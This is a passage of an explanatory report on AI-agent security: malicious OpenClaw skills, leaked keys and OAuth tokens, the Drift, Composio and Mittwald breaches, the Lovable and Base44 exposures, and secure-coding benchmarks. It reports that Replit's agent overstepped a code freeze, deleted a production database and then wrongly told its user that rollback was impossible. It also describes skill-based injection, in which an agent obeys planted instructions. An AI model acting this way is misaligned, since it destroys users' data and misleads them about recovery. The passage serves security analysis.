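Owners can extend the agent with "skills", packages of instructions and sometimes code for particular tasks. Many skills come from a public marketplace called ClawHub, which, according to Kaspersky, did not filter or moderate uploads in early 2026. That January, O'Reilly demonstrated an attack through a backdoored add-on. 404 Media covered the demonstration in *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*. Tenable recounts that the security company Koi then used its own OpenClaw agent to search the marketplace and found a few hundred malicious skills.

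An attacker who distributes a malicious skill does not need a reachable gateway or a stolen token, because the owner installs the skill. The agent may then follow the skill's instructions with all the access the owner has granted. The January documentation told owners to treat skill folders as trusted code, but that advice is hard to follow for owners who cannot read code.

ClawHub later added an automated detector for malicious skills. Trail of Bits reported bypassing it, Cisco's skill scanner, and the three scanners used by another marketplace, skills.sh. Malicious skills are hard to detect partly because a skill can be written in ordinary language, so a scanner has to judge what an agent would do after reading it. An instruction to collect files and send them somewhere could be meant for backup or for theft.

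Malicious skills were still turning up in the summer. On June 25, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported several, two of which installed programs that steal data from Macs. The number of malicious skills on the marketplace does not show how many people installed them.

### The maintainers' response

Under an early version of its security policy, OpenClaw did not treat public internet exposure or prompt injection as vulnerabilities, and it offered no payment for reports. The exclusions covered two of the most likely ways for an owner to be harmed. They are understandable, because a patch cannot stop owners from exposing their own gateways to the internet, and no one has a complete defense against prompt injection.

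By about mid-February, 73 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw had been disclosed, 15 of them found by an AI system at the security company AISLE. The maintainers later counted 1,309 reports between January 10 and April 30, of which they published 535 and closed 746, or 57%, as invalid. They attributed the volume partly to the project's fame, writing that "Every CVE against OpenClaw is a career trophy". Heavy scrutiny does produce more advisories, so the total shouldn't be used to compare OpenClaw with software that few people have examined. Still, the maintainers published almost five advisories a day, which is a lot for someone running the software at home to keep up with.

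Steinberger announced on February 14 that he was joining OpenAI, and SecurityWeek reported that OpenClaw would move to a foundation with OpenAI's financial and technical help. The maintainers still had a lot of code to review. In an interview with GitHub, they said they accepted agent-written changes from people with no development background, but often finished or rewrote the work first.

OpenClaw 2.0, released in late August, made installation easier by postponing some complex settings. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register, the release also added a store for passwords and keys that did not encrypt them on disk, and a sandbox for untrusted code that was off by default.

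An up-to-date installation is much harder for a stranger to enter than one from January, but the agent still has its owner's access. In November, Perry (2026) was still warning employers about this access in *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*. A company could scan its network and find no reachable gateways while an employee's laptop is running an agent that can read the company's email and files.

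## Leaked keys and the accounts they open

An owner can close an open database by correcting its rules. A leaked secret key or access token is harder to contain because it usually works from any computer until it expires or someone revokes it at the service that issued it. The keys in Moltbook's private messages and OpenClaw's files therefore put accounts at other companies at risk.

### Creating and storing a key

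To let an application send email or use an AI model, a developer creates a key in an account with the provider. Many providers let the developer limit what the key can do and set an expiry date. But a key with full access and no expiry date takes less thought to set up, and it never causes confusing errors during development by lacking a permission or expiring.

Defang (2026), a service that deploys applications to the cloud, reported a breach through a GitHub connection it had set up for its own testing. The connection had more permissions than it needed. On November 12, an attacker used it to run code in Defang's release process, copied the production credentials and downloaded the main database. Some of the credentials could also have opened customers' code repositories on GitHub.

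Agents use several kinds of credential, including API keys and OAuth tokens. An API key is a secret that a program sends to a service with each request. OAuth is a standard that lets a user give an application access to an account on another service. The application receives a token instead of the user's password.

| Credential | What it usually opens | How long it usually lasts | Who can revoke it |
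| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| API key | The account of whoever created it | Until someone revokes it | The account's owner or the service |
| OAuth access token | The parts of an account that the user approved | Often minutes or hours, but longer at some services | The user, the service and often the application |
| OAuth refresh token | New access tokens, without asking the user again | Often weeks or longer | The user, the service and often the application |
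| Session token | Everything the user can do after logging in | Until the user logs out or the session expires | The service, or the user by logging out |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI assistants to tools and data, has supported OAuth since March 2025. However, Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) notes that many of the services people want to connect do not support OAuth. Many MCP tools therefore ask for long-lived API keys, which often end up in a configuration file. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* favors obtaining an OAuth token when the program needs one and keeping it in a vault, an encrypted store for credentials, although this takes more work than pasting a key into a file.

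### How keys become public

The simplest mistake is to write the key into the code. The application works, but anyone who gets a copy of the code also gets the key. Keeping the repository private helps only as long as nobody leaks it or makes it public. Internal repositories are six times more likely than public ones to contain keys written into the code, according to a daily.dev (2026) summary of research by the security company GitGuardian. This is presumably because developers do not expect outsiders to read internal code.

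A key can also end up in the files that an application sends to the browser. If a page contacts an email provider directly, for example, its code must include the provider's key. Publishing tools often compress browser code until it looks unreadable, but the key is still there in full. The browser should instead ask a server to send the email, so that only the server holds the key. The server must also check who is making the request, or strangers can send email through it without ever seeing the key.

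Some developers correctly keep their keys in a separate settings file but then commit that file to a public repository. Deleting the file in the next commit leaves the keys in the repository's history, and someone may already have copied them, so the owner has to revoke them.

### Counting leaked keys

GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, scans public GitHub commits for secrets, meaning keys, tokens and passwords. It found about 28.65 million new ones in 2025, up 34% from the year before, according to SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026).

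Most of this increase came from the growing amount of code. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 1.94 billion public commits in 2025, up 43%. Leaks grew more slowly, so leaks per commit fell by about 6%, but leaks per developer have risen by roughly a quarter since 2021. People who publish more code have more chances to leak a key, even if they are no more careless with each change.

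GitGuardian (2026) counted 1,275,105 leaked keys for AI services in 2025, up 81% and about 4% of all the secrets it found. They included 113,000 keys for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Leaks from tools that support the models, such as those that coordinate several models or store data for them to search, grew five times as fast as leaks of the main model providers' keys. According to daily.dev, MCP configuration files contained another 24,008 secrets, although the MCP standard was only about a year old.

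GitGuardian also found secrets in 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. This does not show that the assistant caused the extra leaks, because the commits may differ in other ways. Building a new AI application involves more keys than correcting a typo, and a large commit has more room for a key than a small one. GitGuardian warns against blaming the gap simply on the tool, since developers still control what they publish. A fairer test would compare similar changes by similar developers, with and without the assistant.

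In October 2025 Escape, another company that sells security scanning, published a study of about 5,600 live public applications made with app builders such as Lovable and Base44. Escape's *Methodology* reports more than 400 exposed secrets. That is roughly one for every 14 applications, but the share of applications that leaked a secret is lower if some leaked several. The scan also found more than 2,000 vulnerabilities and 175 cases of exposed personal data, including medical records and bank account numbers.

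GitGuardian and Escape both benefit commercially from high counts. The counts also depend on how well a scanner distinguishes secret keys from publishable ones. GitGuardian searches source code, while Escape examined running applications, so a developer with a private repository would be missing from GitGuardian's public count but could still appear in Escape's.

### Finding and revoking them

Attackers can search public code and web pages for leaked keys, just as security companies do. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reported that hackers were stealing AI access tokens for LLM-jacking, or running AI models at the token owner's expense.

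Owners often leave leaked keys active. GitGuardian runs a free service that alerts developers to leaks, yet 64% of the valid secrets that leaked in 2022 had still not been revoked in 2026, according to daily.dev. Some may belong to empty, abandoned test accounts. In other cases, the owner may not know which programs still use the key and may fear that revoking it would break one of them.

A delay in revoking a leaked key can give an attacker access to much more than the original account. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens and Hijack* (2026) describes an unrevoked master key for LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to many AI models. Attackers used the key to steal GitHub tokens, then published a malicious software package that stole credentials from people who installed it.

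### The Rabbit R1's built-in keys

The Rabbit R1, a handheld AI assistant released in 2024, relied on outside services such as ElevenLabs, which turns text into speech. A group of developers and hackers called Rabbitude obtained its maker's code and found keys for those services written into it.

The keys opened Rabbit's own accounts with its suppliers, but those accounts also held information about its customers. According to Digital Trends, the ElevenLabs key gave access to every past text-to-speech message, so anyone with the key could read the answers the devices had spoken. The key also allowed changes that could have disabled every R1. Rabbitude could also send email as Rabbit, and proved it by writing to 404 Media from the company's internal administrator addresses.

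Rabbitude said publicly in June 2024 that it had been able to read the responses for a month and that Rabbit knew. Rabbit revoked the ElevenLabs key, which stopped its devices from working for a while. Other keys were still valid when Digital Trends published its report.

Rabbit later blamed an employee for the leak. A Rabbitude member told 404 Media that the keys should never have been in the code. Even if an employee leaked the code, storing the keys elsewhere would have made the leak much less damaging.

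### The tokens behind Drift

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' accounts at other services, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and customer records. In August 2025 an attacker stole those tokens.

Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) found that the attacker used the credentials from at least August 8 to August 18 to export large amounts of data from Salesforce accounts. The attacker then searched the data for more credentials, which could open further accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. SecurityWeek later described these as 700 compromised organizations, a stronger claim than Google's.

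Salesloft confirmed the breach on August 19 and revoked Drift's connections to Salesforce the next day, according to Field Effect, a security company. Like the first fix to Moltbook's database, this covered only the part of the problem that was already known. Drift also had tokens for other services, and Wiz reports that the attacker had used some of them on August 9 to enter a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. Google confirmed this on August 28. It revoked the affected tokens, disabled Drift's connection to Workspace, and advised Drift's customers to replace the credentials for every application they had connected.

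Attackers were stealing tokens from connecting services before AI agents became common. GitHub's *Security alert* (2022) describes an attacker who used tokens issued to two developer services, Heroku and Travis CI, to download data from dozens of organizations. The problem continued after Drift. *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) reported in June 2026 that a breach of Klue, a business-intelligence platform connected to Salesforce, had affected at least five security companies.

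AI agents add to the risk because they need many such connections to be useful. Trend Micro (2026) describes how an attacker used a compromised AI vendor to get into the internal systems of Vercel, a web-hosting company. The attack exposed settings from some Vercel customers' projects, although those customers had no direct relationship with the AI vendor.

### Composio's store of credentials

Composio connects AI agents to services such as GitHub, Gmail and Slack, so that developers do not have to build the connections themselves. It stores the credentials for these connections. In May 2026 an attacker reached a cache of these credentials. According to Material Security, which sells email and account security, Composio's disclosure listed 5,001 compromised GitHub tokens, 12 Gmail tokens and a handful for other services. Composio also revoked 5,241 API keys that might have leaked.

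The few Gmail tokens are still important because one person's mailbox can contain password-reset links for many other accounts, while a GitHub token may open only a few unimportant repositories. The damage depends on what each account contained and what the user had allowed the agent to do.

Composio revoked many of the OAuth tokens itself but told customers that it could not revoke API keys their users had created at other services (Composio, 2026). Those users had to revoke those keys themselves. The 5,241 keys that Composio did revoke were presumably for its own service. It also made customers replace their Composio keys and warned that their live projects would stop working until they did.

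Some of the people affected may never have heard of Composio, because they connected their accounts through Hyperagent, an agent product that used it. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) says the company disabled those connections, checked for itself that the OAuth tokens no longer worked, and told users to treat every connected token as potentially exposed. Hyperagent had no confirmation that anyone had misused the tokens.

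Composio later changed how it stores credentials. It lists hashed keys among the improvements, which means it stores a kind of fingerprint that can verify a customer's Composio key but cannot be turned back into the key. Composio cannot do the same with a Gmail token, because it has to present the original token to Google. Any service that acts in users' accounts while they are away needs a way to get usable credentials, and an attacker who gains enough control over the service may be able to use them too.

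### Limiting the damage

**Short-lived tokens** give a thief less time, but the application has to renew them, and a long agent task can stop halfway if renewal fails. Users may also have to log in more often. Refresh tokens avoid much of this inconvenience, but a thief can also use them to get new access tokens, and the Drift attacker stole them as well. A short life does not help if the attacker is fast enough. SecurityWeek describes how researchers at the security company BeyondTrust found a token that expired quickly, then looked for a way to extract and use it in time.

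**Narrow permissions** limit what a thief can do with a valid token. The German web host Mittwald offered an MCP server that let customers manage their websites through AI assistants. Starting on October 27, 2026, an attacker used a flaw in the server to read customers' session tokens. Each token gave access to every project its owner could reach. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) explains that a stolen session token also bypasses two-factor login, because the service issues the token only after checking the password and second factor.

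Mittwald took eight days to notice the attacker and counted 56 compromised projects. It revoked all the tokens and blocked API keys as a precaution. Martin (2026), in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, reported that it was unclear whether the flaw was in Mittwald's code or in the open-source MCP software. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mittwald*, advises users of similar connections elsewhere to limit tokens to single projects or to read-only access, where the service allows it.

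Limiting a token's access is difficult because someone must decide in advance what the agent will need. A read-only token works for an assistant that summarizes website traffic, but fails when the owner asks the assistant to correct a page. If the agent keeps stopping to ask for more access, the owner may eventually approve everything, leaving the token as broad as before.

**Spending caps** limit the bill when a thief runs AI models on a stolen key, but they don't protect data. A cap that stops spending also stops the application, so an unexpectedly busy day or a thief can take it offline by using up the budget. An alert keeps the application running, but the owner keeps paying until someone reads it and acts.

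**Automatic revocation** works even when owners never respond to a warning. A provider that finds one of its own keys in public code can cancel it immediately. But a live application may then suddenly stop working, as Rabbit's devices did, and the owner may not know why. Services can make planned replacements easier by allowing two valid keys at once, so that the owner can install the new one before canceling the old one. After a leak, though, this overlap gives the thief more time to use the old key.

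## Faults in the app builders themselves

If the owner of a Lovable application leaves a database table without access rules, the mistake exposes that application's data, and the owner can correct it. A fault in the app builder itself can affect every application it hosts, including those whose owners set everything up correctly, because the builder runs one login system and one store of projects for all its customers.

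It is not always obvious whether a flaw is in the app builder or in one application made with it. In February 2026 the entrepreneur Taimur Khan found 16 vulnerabilities in a teaching application that Lovable hosted and had featured on its Discover page. The worst was a reversed login check that let anonymous visitors in and kept registered users out. According to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*, the application exposed 18,697 user records, including 4,538 student accounts. Khan reported this to Lovable's support desk, which closed his ticket without replying. Lovable's AI presumably wrote the login check, but the error was in this application's code and did not expose any others.

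The owners of the thousands of Lovable sites that Cornelißen described as sending out email addresses must each review their own site's rules, whereas a builder can fix its own fault for all customers at once. Until it does, customers can do little because they cannot inspect or change the builder's code.

### Base44's login bypass

In July 2025 Wiz found a fault that exposed private applications on Base44, which the website company Wix had recently bought. Businesses were using Base44 for internal chatbots, knowledge bases and personnel tools. They could restrict an application to invited staff by requiring single sign-on, where people log in through their employer's account system.

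Base44's registration system did not enforce the platform's strictest privacy setting. Anyone who knew an application's identifier, which was not secret, could create a verified account and log in as if the owner had invited them. Wiz confirmed the problem on several companies' applications, some of which handled personal data.

Wiz reported the fault on July 9, and Wix fixed it in less than 24 hours. Base44 now checks an application's privacy setting before registering anyone. Wiz verified the fix on July 10 and published its findings on July 29. Customers did not have to do anything because the fault was in software they all shared.

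It is less certain whether anyone had used the bypass earlier. Wiz wrote that Wix had confirmed there was no evidence of past abuse, but Wix itself said only that it had "so far" found no evidence that an attacker had affected any customer, and that it was still investigating. Neither company said when the fault first appeared. An intruder would have had to create an account, and Wiz suggested that owners check their applications' records for unfamiliar registrations from July 9 or before.

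Wiz also found that Base44's privacy labels were misleading. The default setting and one of the two settings with "private" in the name required a login but let anyone sign up. An owner who chose that "private" setting and saw a login screen could reasonably believe that strangers could not get in.

### Lovable's public projects

A misunderstood label also played a large part in Lovable's April 2026 exposure. Lovable stores each project's source code and the owner's conversation with the AI, which can include business plans, error messages and pasted keys.

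The researcher weezerOSINT said on X that anyone with a free Lovable account could read other customers' code, chats and database credentials. Dharampal-Hornby (2026), in *Lovable denies mass data breach*, reported that the researcher's screenshots appeared to confirm access to a project's full chat history, which included names, email addresses and dates of birth. One affected project belonged to Connected Women in AI, a Danish nonprofit. The project's code contained database credentials, and the exposed records included job titles, LinkedIn profiles and Stripe customer numbers, according to The Next Web.

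Lovable gave two explanations on April 20. In the first, it wrote, "We did not suffer a data breach," and blamed its documentation for not making clear what "public" meant. It said that chats on public projects "used to be visible" but no longer were, and that the visibility of those projects' code was intentional. The Next Web applied the word "intentional" to all the exposed data, but Lovable had used it only for the code.

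That evening Lovable apologized for the first statement and gave a fuller history. It had originally treated a public project like a public GitHub repository, where visitors can see everything, but many users thought "public" referred only to the finished application. Lovable gradually changed the settings and at some point blocked access to the chats on all existing public projects. In February 2026, it accidentally removed that block while reorganizing its permissions system.

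| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Before May 2025 | Free users can create only public projects |
| May 2025 | Free users gain the option of private projects, and enterprise customers can no longer make new projects public |
| December 2025 | New projects become private by default on every plan |
| February 2026 | Lovable accidentally reopens the chats on public projects |
| March 3, 2026 | The first report reaches Lovable's program on HackerOne, according to the researcher |
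| April 20, 2026 | Lovable denies a breach, then apologizes and says it has closed the chats again |

A recent error had reopened the chats, but Lovable's first statement made the open chats sound like an old policy it had since dropped. By Lovable's own account, the chats had been open since February, so the exposure lasted between about seven and eleven weeks. News reports often gave the length as 48 days, which counts from the March report.

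HackerOne receives and sorts reports of security flaws for its clients. Lovable said that its "HackerOne partners" had closed the reports without escalating them because they thought the chats were supposed to be visible. This is plausible, since for a long time they were. But HackerOne presumably depends on its clients to tell it what their products should allow, so Lovable is still partly responsible.

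The researcher, weezerOSINT, gave a somewhat different account in posts quoted by The Stack. Lovable, the researcher said, had marked the March report as triaged, meaning that someone had assessed it. Lovable's program later closed another report as a duplicate. This is normal when someone is already fixing the problem, but here a new warning about an open flaw led to no action.

The accounts also differ on what Lovable had fixed before April 20. The researcher used one free account to test two projects by the same developer. Lovable denied access to one created in April 2026 but returned all the source code of an older one, which the developer had edited ten days earlier. The researcher concluded that Lovable had added ownership checks for new projects and left every existing project open. The Next Web put the cutoff at November 2025.

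The newer project may instead have refused the request because it was private. Halborn, a security company, points out that free projects were public by default until December 2025, so the refusal may reflect the new default rather than a separate repair. Either way, the test showed that the older project's code was open, and its owner may have had no idea that the setting mattered.

Lovable confirmed only that it had exposed the chats by mistake. VPNCentral's *Lovable says chat exposure on public projects came from a permissions error* attributes the broader claims about credentials and customer data to researchers and the press. The dispute over the word "breach" makes little difference to someone who pasted a key into a chat. Lovable closed the chats but left the code of public projects visible, because it considered that the correct behavior. Owners with credentials in that code therefore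 still had to revoke them and make the project private.

### Applications that were public by default

A public default falls somewhere between a customer's mistake and a platform fault. The software works as designed, and any owner can change the setting, but the default leads many owners to publish things they meant to keep private.

The Israeli security company RedAccess looked for AI-generated applications while studying how employees use AI tools without their employers' approval. Its researchers could search for them with Google and Bing because Lovable, Replit, Base44 and the web host Netlify let customers publish applications on the companies' own domains. The researchers told Axios that some of the tools made applications public unless the owner changed a setting (*AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data*, 2026).

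In May 2026 RedAccess reported finding about 380,000 publicly accessible "assets" made with these tools. News reports disagreed about how many held sensitive data. Axios put the number at about 5,000. Slashdot's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data*, which quotes WIRED's report at length, reports that more than 5,000 applications had virtually no security and that close to 2,000 of those, or around 40%, seemed to reveal private data.

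The lower figure is the right one. In an article that RedAccess itself contributed to The Hacker News (2026), about 5,000 of the 380,000 assets looked corporate, and more than 2,000 of those held sensitive data. TechTarget also describes the 5,000 as applications for corporate purposes and gives the share with sensitive data as 40%. Axios seems to have merged the last two steps. (WIRED's "close to 2,000" and RedAccess's "more than 2,000" are probably just different roundings of the same count.)

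Two thousand is about 0.5% of 380,000, but this is not a failure rate for AI-built applications, because many of the 380,000 were presumably ordinary public websites. RedAccess also concentrated on applications that appeared to belong to companies, so it could have missed private data in the rest. It did come across one couple's plans for a vacation in Belgium, including their hotel and dinner reservations. RedAccess sells a product for finding applications of this kind.

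Axios verified several exposed applications itself, including one with a Brazilian bank's internal financial information and another with a British cabinet supplier's unredacted customer service conversations. RedAccess described others that held conversations with patients at a children's long-term care facility and summaries of doctor-patient conversations at a hospital. WIRED reported that some applications had only a trivial barrier to access, such as a login that accepted any email address. RedAccess's chief executive, Dor Zvi, said that in some cases he could have gained administrator privileges and even removed the other administrators.

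The builders objected to both the conclusion and the way RedAccess had reported it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that RedAccess had given his company only 24 hours' notice before going to the press and had not shared a list of affected users. Base44 and Lovable said that the reports they received left out the web addresses they needed to investigate. That complaint was reasonable, because a builder cannot easily warn the right owners without the addresses. Netlify did not respond to Axios.

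Masad also argued that it is "expected behavior" for public applications to be reachable, and that owners can change the setting with one click. Base44 said that the owners of two of the applications reported as exposed had deliberately made them public. RedAccess could not always tell from the outside when an application was public on purpose. But it is unlikely that anyone meant to publish a hospital's patient complaints, and Axios found that some of the applications it had seen were no longer public after the companies were notified, which suggests that at least some owners had not wanted them open.

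The one-click argument works only for owners who know the setting exists. Lovable had made new projects private by default five months earlier, but that change applied to the code and chats behind an application, while RedAccess examined the finished applications. An owner could easily confuse the two settings.

### The database Replit's agent deleted

An app builder can also destroy a customer's data without leaking it. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building a web application with Replit's AI agent. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that after nine days of work, the agent deleted a database of executive contacts. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, which meant nothing was supposed to change.

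The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the database because it had destroyed every version. He tried anyway. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces. The wrong answer could have been as harmful as the deletion, since a customer who believed it might have given up on recoverable data.

When Lemkin asked the agent to explain itself, it said it had "panicked instead of thinking", Tom's Hardware reported. A language model can produce a sentence like this whether or not it is true, so the reply is poor evidence of the cause.

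Masad gave a more useful explanation. The agent was working in development, where programmers try out changes, but it could delete data from the production database, which the live application uses. He called this "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never be possible. Lemkin had told the agent not to make changes, but its access permissions still allowed them.

Replit's main response was to start separating development and production databases automatically, which Masad told customers would "prevent this categorically", according to The Stack. An agent that ignores an instruction while testing a change can then damage only test data. Fortune (2025) also lists improvements to the rollback system and a new mode in which the agent can plan but not touch the live code. Masad offered Lemkin a refund and promised to investigate what had gone wrong, NDTV reported.

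The separation protects live data only while the agent is confined to the test side. Finished changes eventually have to reach the live application, and if the agent can transfer them without anyone's approval, it may still be able to delete real records. Separate databases do not prevent leaks either, because the published application still has to read the production database.

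## What controlled tests show about AI-written code

Scans of live applications reflect both the AI's work and the owner's choices, such as which settings to change and what to publish. To judge the code separately, researchers give an AI a fixed task without human help, then test the code it writes.

### How a secure-coding benchmark works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for grading the answers. In a secure-coding benchmark, each task describes a feature but usually not the specific security risk in building it. Researchers then run two sets of tests on the AI's code, neither of which the AI has seen. Functional tests check whether the feature works, and security tests check whether it resists an attack.

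Many of the tasks come from real mistakes. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes SusVibes, a benchmark built from 186 features in open-source Python projects. A human programmer originally wrote each feature with a security flaw that a later change fixed. The researchers deleted each feature and had an AI agent write it again. They took the security tests from the later fix, revised those that demanded one particular solution, and kept only tasks whose tests failed on the flawed version and passed on the repaired one.

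One task was the password check in Django, a popular web framework. When an account has no usable password, Django runs a dummy check so that its reply takes about as long as usual. The agent's version replied immediately in that case. It handled passwords correctly, so it passed the functional tests, but an attacker could have used the time difference to work out which usernames exist.

Let F be the share of solutions that work, and S the share that both work and are secure. Researchers do not count security without function, because code that does nothing passes every security test. S alone is also hard to interpret, since a model can score badly just by failing to write working code. The share of working solutions that are insecure is therefore more useful:

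insecure share of working solutions = 1 − S/F

The agent that wrote the most working code in SusVibes, a research program called SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet, had an F of 57.0% and an S of 11.8%. Its insecure share is 1 − 11.8/57.0, or 79.3%. In numbers of tasks, about 106 solutions worked, and 84 of those were insecure. Someone who accepts code as soon as it works would accept all 106. (An earlier version of the study gave 61% and 10.5%, which Endor Labs' *Is AI coding safe?* still quotes. Those figures make the insecure share 83%.)

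"Secure" here means only that the code passed these tests. It could still contain a different flaw.

### Results on different kinds of task

The best-known early test, *Asleep at the Keyboard?* by Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), examined GitHub Copilot, which at the time completed code as a programmer typed. About 40% of its completions in security-relevant situations were vulnerable, according to *Last Secure Code Benchmark* by Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026). Pearce's team chose situations that invite flaws, so the figure does not apply to all the code Copilot wrote. The team did not test whether the code worked, so the study has no F to compare with later studies.

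Newer benchmarks set larger tasks and test both function and security. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) has the AI write the whole server side of a web application. It combines 28 applications with 14 programming frameworks, for 392 tasks, and tests the results with attacks designed by experts. On average, about half of the working solutions are insecure.

SusVibes starts from the version of a project just before someone fixed the flaw, but the flaw may be years older than that. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SecureVibeBench*, traced 105 flaws in C and C++ projects back to the change that introduced them, then gave agents the same job at the same point in the project's history. All 105 are memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or write parts of memory that it should not touch. (Some papers call this benchmark by its earlier name, SecureAgentBench.)

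LSCBench, published by Wu and colleagues in October 2026, is the newest and broadest of these benchmarks. It has 450 tasks in seven languages, built from 150 real vulnerabilities. For each vulnerability, the agent has to write a single function in one task, a whole file in another and a larger part of the project in a third. The team tested six models from 2026. F ranged from 73.6% to 91.3%, but the highest S, from Claude Fable 5, was 25.1%. Many of the researchers work at Alibaba, whose Qwen model helped write the tasks and was one of the six tested, but Qwen ranked in the middle.

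| Source | Tasks | Agent and model | F | S | Insecure share of working solutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhao and colleagues | SusVibes | SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Chen and colleagues | SecureVibeBench | SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.7% | 23.8% | 49% |
| Wu and colleagues | LSCBench | Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% |

The first two rows show models from 2025, and the third shows one from 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote far more working code than Claude Sonnet 4.5, yet a larger share of it was insecure. This is probably because the tasks contain different kinds of flaw, not because models have become worse at writing secure code.

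The models were also inconsistent on LSCBench. Claude Fable 5 secured all three versions of a task for only about 12% of the vulnerabilities, so it could avoid a flaw in one function and still introduce it when writing the whole file. Most models, though, secured at least as many of the largest tasks as of the smallest. Wu and colleagues suggest that the code around a small gap can lead an agent to repeat the original mistake, while an agent that writes the whole module chooses its own checks.

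### Which flaws the models avoid

Wu and colleagues also grouped their tasks by type of flaw. These are the combined results of all six models:

| Type of flaw | What safe code has to do | Attempts that worked and were secure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory safety | Stay within the memory set aside for the data | 34.3% |
| Paths and files | Keep file operations inside the intended folder | 24.3% |
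| Injection | Stop a user's input from running as a command | 23.9% |
| Deserialization | Limit what uploaded data can create inside the program | 19.0% |
| Access control | Check who may perform an action | 18.3% |
| Input validation | Reject input that breaks the rules | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | Refuse to contact forbidden addresses | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | Withhold private data from a reply | 0.7% |

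The last figure is one success in 144 attempts. The models did best where the defense is part of ordinary careful programming, such as checking a length before copying data. They did worst where the task required deciding which data to withhold or which addresses to refuse, but the description did not mention that decision. A public profiles table that exposes email addresses is the same kind of mistake.

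Part of this low score may be unfair to the models, because the researchers had switched off the tools that would have let the agents ask which data was private. A human programmer with the same description might not have known either, but could have asked.

They also repeated the tests for four of the models with one extra sentence that asked for secure code free of plausible vulnerabilities. This changed F by less than four percentage points, but reduced the insecure share of working solutions considerably for three of the four:

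| Model | Insecure share without the reminder | Insecure share with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72% | 47% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 75% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 76% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76% | 73% |

The reminder was almost no help with information exposure or server-side request forgery.

Zhao and colleagues had less success with an older model. Their main tests already included a general reminder. When they also told the agent exactly which type of flaw to avoid, S rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%, and F fell slightly. When the agent instead listed the likely flaws itself before starting, S reached 14.5%, but F fell from 57% to 50%. Some solutions became secure, but others that had been both secure and correct stopped working.

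### Whether security has improved as fast as function

Endor Labs, which sells security tools for coding agents, has run many models on the SusVibes tasks. It tells each agent to follow good security practice but does not mention the flaw. The results below come from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* and, for the last three models, from Haynes (2026), *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*. All the models ran in Claude Code, so differences between agent programs should have little effect on the results.

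| Model | Tested in 2026 | F | S | Insecure share of working solutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | February 11 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | February 25 | 68.7% | 8.4% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 16 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 16 | 76.5% | 16.8% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 29 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5.0 | By September | 60.3% | 19.6% | 68% |
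| Claude Opus 5 | By September | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | By September | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

Between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.6, F rose sharply, but the share of working solutions that were insecure hardly changed. S rose only because more of the code worked. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, S tripled while F fell slightly. Over the whole series, F roughly doubled and S increased sixfold, but S started so low that more than half of the working solutions are still insecure.

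Haynes describes the newest models as a step change because the share of working solutions that were secure rose from roughly 30% to 42% when Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra replaced their predecessors. That comparison slightly overstates the improvement, since Opus 5 had already reached 44%, and the older GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's agent Codex, had reached about 36% in April. Haynes also suggests that the two companies' models scored nearly the same because of something about the problem itself, but two results are weak evidence for that.

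These scores depend on the agent and the framework as well as the model. In Endor Labs' *Claude Fable 5 take two*, S for Fable 5 was 29% in Cursor, a code editor with its own agent, and 19% in Claude Code. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had two agents build the same web application, ran 33 attacks on the results, and concluded that the overall scores mostly reflected the frameworks.

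A model may also have seen the right answer during training, because the original flaws and fixes are public. Endor Labs looks for signs of this and counts recalled solutions as failures (Compagna, 2026, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*). If it counted them as successes, Opus 5 would beat Fable 5.1 on security, 46.4% to 41.3%. Counting them as failures probably makes the scores slightly too low, since a model might have solved some of those tasks without remembering the answer.

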